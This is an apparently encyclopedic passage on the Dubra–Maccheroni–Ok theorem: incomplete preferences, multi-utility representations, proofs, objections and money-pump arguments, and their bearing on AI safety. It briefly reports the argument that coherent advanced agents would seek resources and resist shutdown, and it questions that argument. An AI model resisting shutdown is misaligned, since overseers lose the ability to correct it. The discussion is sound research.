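# The Dubra–Maccheroni–Ok theorem and incomplete preferences in AI agents

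## Incomplete preferences and expected utility

The Dubra–Maccheroni–Ok theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents choose, or should choose, when outcomes are uncertain. It concerns agents that cannot rank every pair of options. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a set of utility functions can describe such an agent if the agent meets the other standard conditions of expected utility theory. The agent ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. The idea goes back to the 1940s. More recently, AI safety researchers have taken an interest in it, and some want to build agents with incomplete preferences because they think such agents would let people switch them off.

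### The classical theorem

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 30% chance of tea and a 70% chance of milk. Tea for certain is also a lottery. An agent weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q, written p ≿ q, if it ranks p at least as high as q. If it weakly prefers p to q but not q to p, it strictly prefers p, which is the ordinary meaning of "prefer". If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent between them.

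John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, built expected utility theory on four axioms about weak preference:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries p and q, either p ≿ q or q ≿ p, or both.
- Transitivity: if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. In symbols, p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1−α)r ≿ αq + (1−α)r, for any r and any α above 0 and up to 1.
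- Continuity: if one sequence of lotteries converges to p and another to q, and each lottery in the first is weakly preferred to its partner in the second, then p ≿ q.

In the modern statement by Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a continuous and bounded function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that p ≿ q exactly when the expected value of u under p is at least its expected value under q. Hara and colleagues treat Continuity as a regularity condition that no experiment could test. The other three they regard as real claims about rational behaviour, and many experimental subjects violate them. (Some versions of the theorem use a different continuity condition: if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of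 the two.)

Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and we assign tea a utility of 1 and milk a utility of 0. Under the four axioms, there is exactly one probability at which this person is indifferent between coffee for certain and a gamble that yields tea with that probability and milk otherwise. If that probability is 0.7, coffee has a utility of 0.7. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, but the person's preferences determine where coffee falls between milk and tea. Once every drink has a utility, the person's preference between any two lotteries over drinks depends only on their expected utilities.

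### Indifference and preferential gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that an agent can lack a strict preference between X and Y for two reasons. It may be indifferent, ranking the two options equally, or it may have a preferential gap, ranking neither at least as high as the other. A preferential gap violates Completeness. An agent that has to choose will choose something in either case, so picking sometimes X and sometimes Y does not show that it is indifferent.

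A small improvement to one option, called a "sweetening", distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. Thornley's example of indifference is a choice between two pots of ten dollar bills. If either pot gains a dollar, the agent prefers that pot. His example of a gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where the agent prefers neither. If a dollar is added to the egg, the agent may still prefer neither, even though it prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

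No single real-valued utility function can fit this pattern. If lack of preference meant equal utility, then u(egg) = u(album) = u(egg + $1), which contradicts the preference for the extra dollar.

Preferences with gaps can still be transitive, because transitivity constrains only weak preferences, and an agent with a gap between two options weakly prefers neither. The absence of a preference, however, is not transitive. In the drinks example, someone with a gap might prefer coffee to the gamble when the chance of tea is below 0.6, prefer the gamble when it is above 0.8, and have no preference in between. The utility of coffee then corresponds to a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

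Preferences can have gaps even between ordinary goods. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) describes a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Offered four apples for two oranges, the consumer prefers neither the trade nor keeping the oranges, and a fifth apple might not change that. But Lederman notes that people who consider incomplete preferences rational generally hold that a large enough improvement to one option will produce a preference.

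### Doubts about completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about the completeness axiom, and conceded that a person may not always be able to decide between two alternatives. They defended it partly on the grounds that the rival method of the time, which mapped preferences with indifference curves, needed it too. Without the axiom, they wrote, a mathematical theory was still possible and would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they found this more complicated and less satisfactory and did not work it out. Elsewhere in their book, they called it "very dubious" whether treating the axiom as valid was appropriate or even convenient, a remark quoted in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021).

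Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed the first systematic theory of expected utility for agents with incomplete preferences. Aumann thought all the axioms of expected utility were inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but he considered completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, even as a standard for ideally rational agents. He questioned whether rationality requires anyone to have a definite ranking of every pair of lotteries.

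Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok added reasons from economics for allowing incomplete preferences in an early manuscript of their paper, written under the pseudonym Manolo (2002). Sometimes the decision-maker is several people, such as a coalition whose members want different things. If the coalition prefers one option to another only when all its members do, it has no ranking where they disagree. Welfare economists use the same kind of standard when they call one social state better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Completeness is almost automatic if an economist defines preference by observed choice, but if preferences are psychological states that lie behind choices, it is ordinary for a theory to allow indecision.

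Aumann replaced the classical utility function with a one-way utility, or "Aumann utility". This is a function u that gives p a higher expected utility than q whenever the agent prefers p to q, and gives them equal expected utilities whenever the agent is indifferent. The converse does not hold, because the agent may have a gap between p and q even when p has the higher expected utility.

Suppose the egg has utility 5 and the egg plus a dollar has utility 6. The album could have utility 2 or utility 9. Both assignments respect the agent's only preference among the three options, but both also rank the album against the egg, which the agent does not do. Someone who saw only the numbers could not tell which pairs the agent leaves unranked. The complaint in the Manolo manuscript is that a one-way utility contains strictly less information than the preferences it came from. A set of utility functions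 with unanimity as the test preserves the information about unranked pairs, which was the main reason to look for such a set.

The one-way approach also had a technical problem. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption. Dubra and colleagues later proved that a continuous one-way utility exists whenever the set of outcomes is compact and preferences satisfy Independence and their version of Continuity. (Any finite set of outcomes is compact, and so is the set of all sums of money from $0 to $1.) Their proof selects countably many of the agent's utility functions and adds them with shrinking weights. If the agent prefers p to q, every function in the sum ranks p at least as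 high as q and at least one ranks it higher, so the sum is higher for p.

### Unsettled values and unsettled beliefs

The agent does not rank the album against the egg because it has not settled how much each matters. An agent's preferences can also be incomplete because it has not settled what to believe. The economist Truman Bewley developed this idea in 1986 with an agent that has one utility function and many probability distributions. The agent prefers one bet to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution.

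Suppose a bet on a horse is worth 10 units of utility if the horse wins and nothing otherwise, and the agent can only narrow the chance of winning to between 40% and 60%. The bet's expected utility is then between 4 and 6, so the agent has no preference between the bet and a sure 5 units. It also has no preference between the bet and a sure 5.5, although it prefers 5.5 to 5. This is a real preferential gap, and it comes from the imprecise probability. The sweetening test shows that a gap exists but doesn't identify its source.

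Better information about the horse may narrow the range of probabilities until the agent has a preference, but someone could know every fact about the egg and the album and still be unable to rank them. The Dubra–Maccheroni–Ok theorem is about this second kind of gap, which comes from values, not beliefs. Its lotteries have known probabilities, so only the utility function can vary. Other economists have allowed for both kinds of gap at once, with many utilities and many probabilities.

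### What an agent does at a gap

An agent with complete preferences can choose an option that it ranks at least as high as every other available option. If its preferences are incomplete, there may be no such option. The agent still has to act, but its preferences do not determine how. It might toss a coin, keep what it already has, or follow some rule unrelated to its preferences.

Under Maximality, a common minimal rule, an agent may choose any option unless it prefers another available one. If the egg, the egg plus a dollar and the album are all on offer, Maximality excludes the plain egg and permits either of the others. If strict preference is transitive and there are finitely many options, at least one is always permissible. Maximising a one-way utility also leads to a permissible option, but it singles out particular ones and hides that others were also permissible. Maximality applies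 to one choice at a time. The money-pump debate concerns whether an agent that follows it could trade its way to a loss over several choices.

When two options are incomparable for an agent, it may choose either, so its choice is poor evidence of preference. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, raise this problem about the data that companies use to align language models with human values. Annotators must pick one of two answers and usually cannot reply that the answers are incomparable. Someone forced to choose between incomparable answers may pick differently on different days, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine that assumes complete preferences will model such a person as less than fully rational. In their model this is a safety problem, because the machine then has less reason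 to leave decisions to that person.

A language model can choose decisively without having complete preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a single utility function, plus random noise, to each model's choices. The fit was better for larger models. These models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues read as "a form of emerging completeness". *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports an even closer fit for seven recent models. A single ranking predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. However, a model that always breaks ties the same way would look decisive even on pairs it does not rank, and a high average score may come mostly from pairs that are easy to rank.

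A sharper test uses the frequencies of choices. If choices come from one set of scores plus independent noise, then a model that picks A over B and B over C at least half the time must pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. An agent with a gap could easily break this condition. For example, it may nearly always choose the egg plus a dollar over the egg, and split evenly between the egg and the album. The condition then requires it to choose the egg plus a dollar over the album nearly always, but it still splits evenly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations for every model and dataset it tested, and no single ordering with independent noise could account for them. Gaps are one possible cause and sensitivity to context is another. Telling them apart requires sweetening the options.

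### Why completeness matters for AI

An old argument about advanced AI depends heavily on completeness. Its proponents hold that certain "coherence theorems" show that unless an agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of one utility function, it will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another it could have followed. They claim that advanced agents will not make such mistakes and will therefore be expected utility maximisers. Many add that such agents would tend to seek resources and resist being shut down.

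In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley reviewed the results that people cite for the first step and found that none establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that agents who satisfy the four axioms maximise expected utility, but it doesn't concern dominated strategies or show that agents will satisfy the axioms. The Complete Class Theorem, a result from statistics, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining results are the money-pump arguments, which try to show that an agent who violates an axiom can end up with something worse than it could have kept for free. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published such arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but those for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity assume Completeness. An agent with even one preferential gap is not an expected utility maximiser, and Gustafsson's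 arguments for the other three axioms don't apply to it unless there is a separate argument against the gap.

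## How a set of utility functions represents incomplete preferences

The 2004 theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok concerns weak preferences that are transitive and reflexive, where reflexive means that the agent ranks every lottery at least as high as itself. If the outcomes form a compact metric space, such preferences satisfy Independence and Continuity if and only if there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

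p ≿ q exactly when E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every u in U.

Here E(u, p) is the expected value of u under p. A set that meets this condition is a multi-utility representation of the preferences. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed if it contains the limits of sequences of its members.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, restate the theorem for finitely many outcomes and note that the preferences are complete if and only if a single function is enough to represent them. The classical theorem is therefore a special case. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, interprets the set as describing an agent that is unsure of its future tastes or attitudes to risk, with one function for each possibility.

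### An example with apples and oranges

Let (a, o) stand for gaining a apples and o oranges, with negative numbers for losses, so that (0, 0) means keeping what one has. Suppose only finitely many such trades are possible, and a consumer's preferences have a multi-utility representation with two functions, the number of apples gained and the number of oranges gained. The consumer weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first gives at least as many apples and at least as many oranges in expectation.

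| Option | Expected apples | Expected oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Keep what one has, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Four apples for two oranges, (4, −2) | 4 | −2 |
| Four apples for one orange, (4, −1) | 4 | −1 |
| Even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) | 1 | 1 |

The consumer prefers (4, −1) to (4, −2), because they get the same number of apples and give up one fewer orange. But they have no preference between either of these trades and (0, 0). Since improving the trade by one orange does not produce a preference, the consumer has a preferential gap between (4, −2) and (0, 0).

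In the last row, an even lottery between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) yields one apple and one orange on average. Both functions give the lottery a higher expected value than (0, 0), so the consumer prefers it to (0, 0), even though they have no preference between (0, 0) and either of the lottery's possible results.

These two functions are extreme because they leave every trade-off unranked, even a hundred apples for one orange. A more ordinary consumer might have the functions a + 3o and 3a + o. This consumer would give up two oranges for seven apples, since the trade raises the functions by 1 and 19. Giving up two oranges for four apples changes them by −2 and 10, so that trade is still unranked. The even lottery has an expected utility of 4 on both functions, so this consumer also prefers it to (0, 0).

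### From axioms to utility functions

The proof for finitely many outcomes is short. With n outcomes, a lottery is a list of n probabilities. For two lotteries p and q, the difference p − q lists how much probability each outcome gains or loses when p replaces q, and these n numbers sum to zero.

We first show that only the direction of this difference matters. Suppose r ≿ s, and p − q = λ(r − s) for some positive λ. Then p + λs = q + λr. Dividing by 1 + λ turns each side into a lottery, so a mixture of p and s is the same lottery as a mixture of q and r. Because r ≿ s, Independence implies that the agent weakly prefers this lottery to the corresponding mixture of q and s. The agent therefore weakly prefers p mixed with s to q mixed with s. Independence lets us cancel s, so p ≿ q.

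The Manolo manuscript assumes only that mixing preserves a weak preference, and derives the cancellation from Continuity. If the agent weakly prefers p to q when each has weight α in a mixture with r, two uses of Independence extend the preference to the weight 2α/(1 + α). Repeating this step from 1/2 raises the weight to 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on towards 1, so Continuity gives p ≿ q.

Let K be the set of all differences p − q for which p ≿ q, together with all their positive multiples. By the first step, p ≿ q exactly when p − q is in K. K is a cone, meaning that it contains all positive multiples of its members, and it is also convex. To show convexity, suppose p ≿ q and r ≿ s. By Independence, ½p + ½r ≿ ½q + ½r and ½q + ½r ≿ ½q + ½s. By Transitivity, ½p + ½r ≿ ½q + ½s, so (p − q) + (r − s) is in K. The same argument works for unequal weights.

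K is also closed. Suppose a sequence in K converges to some d. If d is zero, it is in K because preferences are reflexive. Otherwise, we split each member of the sequence into its positive and negative entries. The two parts have equal totals, and dividing by that total turns them into two lotteries. The agent weakly prefers the lottery from the positive entries. These lotteries converge as the sequence does, so by Continuity the preference holds at the limit, and d is in K.

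Finally, suppose the agent does not weakly prefer p to q. Then p − q lies outside K, and some hyperplane through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates it from K. This means there are coefficients c₁, …, cₙ such that c₁d₁ + … + cₙdₙ is never negative for d in K but is negative for d = p − q. If we treat cᵢ as the utility of outcome i, the sum for p − q is the expected utility of p minus that of q. This utility function never gives a weakly preferred lottery the lower expected utility, but it gives p a lower expected utility than q. The set of all functions whose sums are never negative on K is therefore a multi-utility representation. The converse also holds, because mixing and limits preserve weak inequalities between expected utilities.

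With only the outcomes (0, 0), (4, −2) and (−2, 4), K can be drawn in two dimensions. Let x be the probability that a change of lottery adds to (4, −2) and y the probability that it adds to (−2, 4), with the probability of (0, 0) adjusting to keep the total at 1. Expected apples change by 4x − 2y and expected oranges by 4y − 2x. Neither falls when x/2 ≤ y ≤ 2x, so K is a wedge between two lines, one for each utility function. Replacing (0, 0) with (4, −2) corresponds to the point (1, 0), and the reverse change corresponds to (−1, 0). Both points lie outside the wedge, so there is a gap between the two outcomes. Replacing (0, 0) with the even lottery corresponds to (½, ½), which lies inside the wedge.

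### Infinitely many outcomes

When there are infinitely many outcomes, the hard step is to show that K is closed, and the proof uses compactness there. The proof also uses a fairly strong form of Continuity, and Dubra and colleagues did not know whether a weaker form would be enough.

McCarthy and colleagues studied this question for mixture spaces, which are sets of options that can be mixed in any proportion. Lotteries are the main example. Their weaker condition, mixture continuity, requires an agent to weakly prefer y to z if it prefers every mixture of x and y to z, however small the share of x. With the other axioms, this guarantees a multi-utility representation if the space has countable dimension, as it does with finitely many outcomes. But on every mixture space of uncountable dimension, some preferences satisfy mixture continuity and have no such representation. The space of lotteries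 over an infinite compact space has uncountable dimension, so the 2004 theorem would be false if mixture continuity replaced Continuity.

McCarthy and colleagues also found that adding a condition they call countable domination restores the result. It requires a countable list of ranked pairs such that, for any ranked pair, some pair on the list has a difference in value that is not infinitely smaller than the first pair's.

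Dubra and colleagues also left open whether an analogous theorem holds for lotteries that each have only finitely many possible results. Leonetti showed that it holds if the set of all outcomes is countable and fails if that set is uncountable. None of these complications affect an agent that distinguishes only finitely many outcomes.

### How many utility functions?

A classical utility function is unique except for its zero and unit. Similarly, two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same closed convex cone once all constant functions are included. So one can multiply functions in a set by positive numbers, add them together, add constants or take limits, and put the results in the set without changing the preferences it represents.

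In the fruit example, we could add a third function that counts total fruit, a + o. A lottery with at least as many expected apples and at least as many expected oranges also has at least as much expected fruit, so adding this function doesn't change any ranking. We could add a thousand more sums with positive weights in the same way. We therefore can't learn much about the agent by counting the functions in a representation, and the theorem doesn't identify them with separate values or with subagents on a committee.

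The smallest number of functions that can represent the preferences is more informative. It is two in this example, but it can be infinite. Suppose the outcomes are a continuous range of sums of money, and all an agent's preferences follow from its preferring more money to less. It weakly prefers p to q only if, for every amount, p gives at least as high a chance of receiving that amount or more. This relation is first-order stochastic dominance. The set of all continuous increasing functions represents it, but no finite set does. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, notes that the smallest number can be infinite even with finitely many outcomes.

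Weighted sums also appear when economists combine the preferences of several people. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed that if each person and society have complete preferences that satisfy the classical axioms, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society maximises a weighted sum of individual utilities. Danan and colleagues extended this to people who each have a set of utility functions. Under a technical condition, every function in society's set must be a weighted sum that takes one function from each person's set, but society's set can leave out many of the possible combinations.

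Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, proposed a principle that prevents this. If nobody ranks policy B at least as high as policy A, society should not do so either. This covers cases where some people prefer A to B and everyone else is unable to compare them, to which the usual unanimity principle does not apply. If there is at least one pair of outcomes that every function ranks the same way, the new principle holds exactly when, for every combination of individual functions, society's set contains some weighted sum of them. Together, the two principles imply that if all individuals have the same set of functions, society must have that set too, up to the choice of zeros and units.

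### Choosing with a set of functions

With a set of functions, Maximality excludes an option only if some alternative does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. Evren showed that maximising one function at a time can select an option that Maximality excludes. The function that counts apples gives (4, −2) and (4, −1) the same value, so maximising it might lead to (4, −2), even though the consumer prefers (4, −1). The theorem guarantees that no function reverses a strict preference, but some functions may give both options the same value.

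Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, proved that under the same axioms there is always a set in which every function gives the preferred lottery a strictly higher expected value. The proof adds a small multiple of one of Aumann's one-way utilities to each function. Total fruit is such a utility here, so the new functions are a + ε(a + o) and o + ε(a + o), for every positive ε. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, lotteries that were incomparable under the original set remain incomparable.

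As with any one-way utility, maximizing one of these functions always selects a permissible option, but some permissible options may not maximize any of them. Suppose the expected apples and oranges of the available lotteries fill a disc. The lottery with the most expected oranges is permissible. But every function in the new set gives apples some weight, so each is maximized by a lottery with more expected apples and fewer expected oranges.

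Evren avoided both problems by changing the axioms. He represents an agent's preferences with a compact set of utility functions, all of which rank one lottery above another whenever the agent strictly prefers it. If the available lotteries form a convex set, maximising each function in turn yields exactly the permissible options. Evren replaces Continuity with the requirement that strict preferences remain after sufficiently small changes to either lottery. No agent with both strict preferences and gaps can satisfy both this requirement and Continuity, so Evren's is a rival theory of incomplete preferences rather than a refinement of the 2004 theorem.

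When the agent can't randomise, the two ways of choosing can differ even for Evren's agents. If (0, 0), (4, −2) and (−2, 4) are the only options, Maximality permits all three, because the consumer doesn't prefer any of them to another. But no weighted average of the two fruit functions ranks (0, 0) highest. With weight t on apples and 1 − t on oranges, (4, −2) is worth 6t − 2 and (−2, 4) is worth 4 − 6t. These values sum to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more, while (0, 0) is worth 0.

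### Lederman's objection

Lederman objects to the consumer's preference for the even lottery over (0, 0) because it violates a principle he calls Negative Dominance. Under this principle, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The principle is hard to dispute when preferences are complete, because it then means that if every outcome of one lottery is at least as good as every outcome of another, the first lottery is at least as good as the second.

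In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2024) defends the principle with the story of Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and faces the same numbers as the fruit consumer. Mira has no preference between keeping what she has and making either of the two trades. But according to the multi-utility theory, she prefers a coin flip between the trades to keeping what she has. She does not enjoy gambling, nor is she trying to avoid a decision. Lederman concludes that nothing could explain her preference, since the flip will give her one of two trades that she does not prefer to what she has.

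A defender of the theory could explain it by pointing out that the lottery is worth exactly 1 more than Mira's present holdings, whatever weight t she gives to one item and 1 − t to the other. This is a good answer if she is unsure which tastes she will turn out to have, as in Leonetti's interpretation, but it is less convincing if she has no exchange rate between marbles and matchsticks to discover.

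Negative Dominance is weaker than a principle that compares gambles one coin face at a time. Suppose the first gamble gives (1, 2) on heads and (2, 1) on tails, and the second gives (2, 0) on heads and (0, 2) on tails. The fruit consumer has a gap on heads and another on tails, so the stronger principle forbids a preference between the gambles. But the first gamble is plainly better, because (2, 1) is better than (2, 0), (1, 2) is better than (0, 2), and all four outcomes have the same chance. Negative Dominance allows this preference because it compares each outcome of one gamble with every outcome of the other.

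One might try to keep Negative Dominance by no longer valuing every lottery at its expected apples and oranges. Lederman shows that this is not enough if the agent satisfies Independence. Suppose only that the consumer values a lottery at its expectation when its outcomes differ in a single fruit. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The consumer is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of gaining or losing four apples. The same holds for four oranges.
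2. By Independence, they are indifferent between (0, 0) and a lottery that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) a quarter of the probability each.
3. Improve two of these outcomes, from (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and from (0, −4) to (4, −4). By Independence, the consumer prefers the improved lottery to (0, 0).
4. In the improved lottery, (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in oranges, so an even chance of the two is as good as (4, −2). Similarly, (0, 4) and (−4, 4) are together as good as (−2, 4).
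5. By Independence again, the improved lottery is as good as an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4). The consumer therefore prefers that lottery to (0, 0), which Negative Dominance forbids.

The argument requires gaps in both directions, for apples traded against oranges and for oranges traded against apples, but not all such trades have to be unranked. Lederman also proves versions for consumers who value each extra apple less than the last or who dislike risk, as long as every lottery over one fruit is as good as some sure amount of it.

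A set of utility functions can satisfy both principles if it includes every function that never falls when the consumer gets more of either fruit, as in the example of the agent that only likes more money. Lederman proves that these preferences obey Negative Dominance. The drawback is that, given a choice between keeping what they have and a coin flip that either gains them a hundred apples or loses them one, such a consumer does not prefer even this coin flip.

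The argument for keeping Independence uses sequences of gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Mira plays gamble A or gamble C, and a second arrangement is the same except that it offers gamble B instead of A. If she weakly prefers A to B, it seems she should weakly prefer the first arrangement to the second. The only further assumption Independence needs is that a single gamble with the same overall chances is as good as the sequence, which is reasonable for someone who does not care how many coins are tossed.

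Lederman explores giving up Independence instead. In his alternative theory, the agent values a lottery at its expectation only if it can compare every pair of the lottery's possible outcomes. If one lottery stochastically dominates another, the agent prefers the dominant one. He proves that this theory is consistent with Negative Dominance, but it has odd consequences. The consumer is indifferent between (0, 0) and the gamble on four apples, and between (0, 0) and the gamble on four oranges, but not between (0, 0) and a coin toss that decides which gamble to play. Familiar violations of Independence come from people who care especially about a lottery's worst results, and Lederman does not see how that could explain this one. He also found no simple formula for a utility function, or a set of them, that would generate such preferences. The multi-utility theory is much easier to work with,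 but that does not answer the complaint about Mira.

One can also give up incompleteness. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) combines Negative Dominance with the weak principle that one lottery is better than another if it gives some individuals unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With modest further assumptions, the two principles rule out incompleteness in how good different lives are for the people who live them, and many kinds of incompleteness in moral rankings. This argument is about which lives and outcomes are better, so it does not directly show that an agent's own preferences between apples and oranges must be complete.

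## Whether agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited

Suppose an agent owns the Fabergé egg and a dollar, and it has a preferential gap between the wedding album and the egg, whether or not the egg comes with the dollar. A trader offers the album for the egg and the dollar. The agent doesn't prefer what it has, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and again the agent may accept. It now has only the egg, which it likes less than the egg and the dollar it could have kept by refusing to trade.

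Maximality permits both swaps but requires neither. If the agent accepts the first and refuses the second, the trader has exchanged an album for an egg and a dollar, which the trader may not want. Philosophers call a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. This one is non-forcing, so it is a poor way to make money, but it may still reveal a fault in the agent's preferences.

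### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins by arguing that the agent should refuse the first swap. Making both swaps is irrational, so if the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, one of the two choices must be a mistake. It can't be the second, because by then the agent can no longer get the egg with the dollar and doesn't prefer the album to the plain egg, so it must be the first. Gustafsson adds that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so the first swap is irrational even if the agent would go on to refuse the second.

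An agent that takes this precaution is vulnerable to another scheme. The agent owns the egg, and the trader makes up to four offers. Trading ends if the agent accepts one, and the agent keeps the egg if it refuses all four.

| Offer | If it accepts | What it expects if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg minus $1 | Egg minus $2, or album | Accept |
| 2 | Egg minus $2 | Album | Either |
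| 3 | Album | Egg, or album minus $1 | Accept |
| 4 | Album minus $1 | Egg | Either |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it has a gap and might accept or refuse. At the third offer, refusing could leave it with the album minus $1 and could not lead to anything it prefers to the album, so it follows the precaution and accepts. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and the agent has a gap between these too. At the first offer, refusing could leave it with the egg minus $2 and could not lead to anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. It therefore pays $1, although it could have kept the egg for free. If the gaps persist after further small payments, a longer version of the scheme can cost the agent a large sum.

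Besides the premises about where the mistake lies, the argument assumes that agents reason backwards in this way, and that if a gap survives a small loss on one side, it survives some small loss on the other. It also treats preferences as irrational if they lead to exploitation in any possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson does not claim that such situations will arise or that avoiding them is useful. So even if the argument is sound, it does not imply that AI systems will come to have complete preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* also distinguishes what rationality requires from what advanced agents will do. Psychologists also dispute that rationality requires completeness. *Choices without preferences* (2025) describes completeness as neither compelling as a norm nor plausible as psychology, and develops an account of rational choice without it.

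An agent can complete its preferences and still be vulnerable to money pumps. If the gaps come from unsettled beliefs, the agent might fill them by ranking each bet by its lowest expected utility. Suppose it puts a horse's chance of winning between 40% and 60%. It prefers a bet on heads in a fair coin toss to an equal bet on the horse, and a bet on tails to an equal bet against the horse.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider an agent that prefers a bet on heads to a bet on a horse, and a bet on tails to a bet against the horse. They prove that the agent can foresee abandoning one of these preferences whatever it learns. Suppose it will learn whether the coin and the race match, meaning heads and a win or tails and a loss. If they match, bets on heads and on the horse pay in the same cases, so the agent is indifferent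 between them. It is likewise indifferent between a bet on tails and a bet against the horse. If they don't match, heads pays exactly when a bet against the horse does, and tails pays exactly when a bet on the horse does. The agent may then rank the horse at least as high as heads, which undoes its first preference. Otherwise it prefers heads to the horse, so it also prefers betting against the horse to betting on tails, which undoes its second preference. Elga and Gustafsson argue that an agent that foresees such a reversal is open to a money pump.

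### Remembering what one turned down

Of the results that Thornley reviewed, only the money-pump arguments could show that preferential gaps lead to losses. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but these arguments constrain degrees of belief, not preferences.

Thornley answers the money pumps with a policy under which the agent never chooses an option that it disprefers to one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, the agent therefore refuses the plain egg. In the four-offer scheme, it can refuse every offer. Once it has turned down the album at the third offer, it won't take the album minus a dollar at the fourth, so it keeps the egg.

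The policy never requires the agent to act against a strict preference if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose it can take X now or go on to choose between Y and Z. If it prefers X to both, it takes X. If it prefers X to Y but not to Z, it may go on, and the policy then rules out Y and leaves Z. Choosing Z would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z, but then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z and would have taken X. An agent that doesn't know which offers are coming may still end up with something worse than it could have had, but Thornley attributes this to its ignorance, not its preferences.

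This is a mild form of resolute choice, which means making a plan and keeping to it at later choices. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* similarly appeals to foresight and memory to defend agents with cyclic preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Keeping to a plan is harder for them than for an agent at a gap, who has no contrary preference to overcome. Agents with cyclic preferences must at some point refuse an option they prefer, which Gustafsson considers irrational.

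Gustafsson also considers this milder form and accepts that it would defeat the argument for completeness if rationality required agents to follow it, but objects that past options should not matter. At the fourth offer, the album is no longer available, and the agent's earlier refusal of it is a sunk cost. Taking the album minus a dollar would make that refusal look foolish but would not be irrational now.

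This is a reasonable point about what rationality requires, but it doesn't show that an agent would do anything wrong by keeping the egg. The agent needs some way to choose between options it can't rank, and using its memory of past offers does it no harm. An agent that knows it will keep the egg has no obvious reason to pay a dollar to avoid the choice. The least convincing step in Gustafsson's argument is the claim that such an agent would still be wrong to refuse the first offer.

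### Committees with vetoes

An agent can also avoid the egg pump without remembering anything, by keeping what it has whenever it has no preference. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth described an agent that, given anchovy or mushroom pizza, keeps whichever it already has. Wentworth argued that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be seen as a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto. The committee trades only when all its members agree, which is the unanimity test of a multi-utility representation. When there is a gap between two options, at least one member vetoes the trade, so the committee keeps what it has.

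In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) reject this conclusion. They argue that the members can gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes, and they credit this counterargument to the researcher Nate Soares.

The fruit consumer can serve as such a committee, with one member who counts apples and one who counts oranges. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the consumer starts with a commitment to trade two oranges for four apples, (4, −2), or with no trade, (0, 0). In the first case, a seller offers to cancel the trade. In the second, the seller offers four apples for one orange, (4, −1). The apple member vetoes the cancellation and the orange member vetoes the new trade. The table compares these vetoes with the other plans the members could have agreed on before the flip.

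| Offers accepted | Expected apples | Expected oranges | Value of four apples that fits the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | −1 | None |
| Cancellation only | 0 | 0 | At most one orange |
| New trade only | 4 | −1.5 | At least two oranges |
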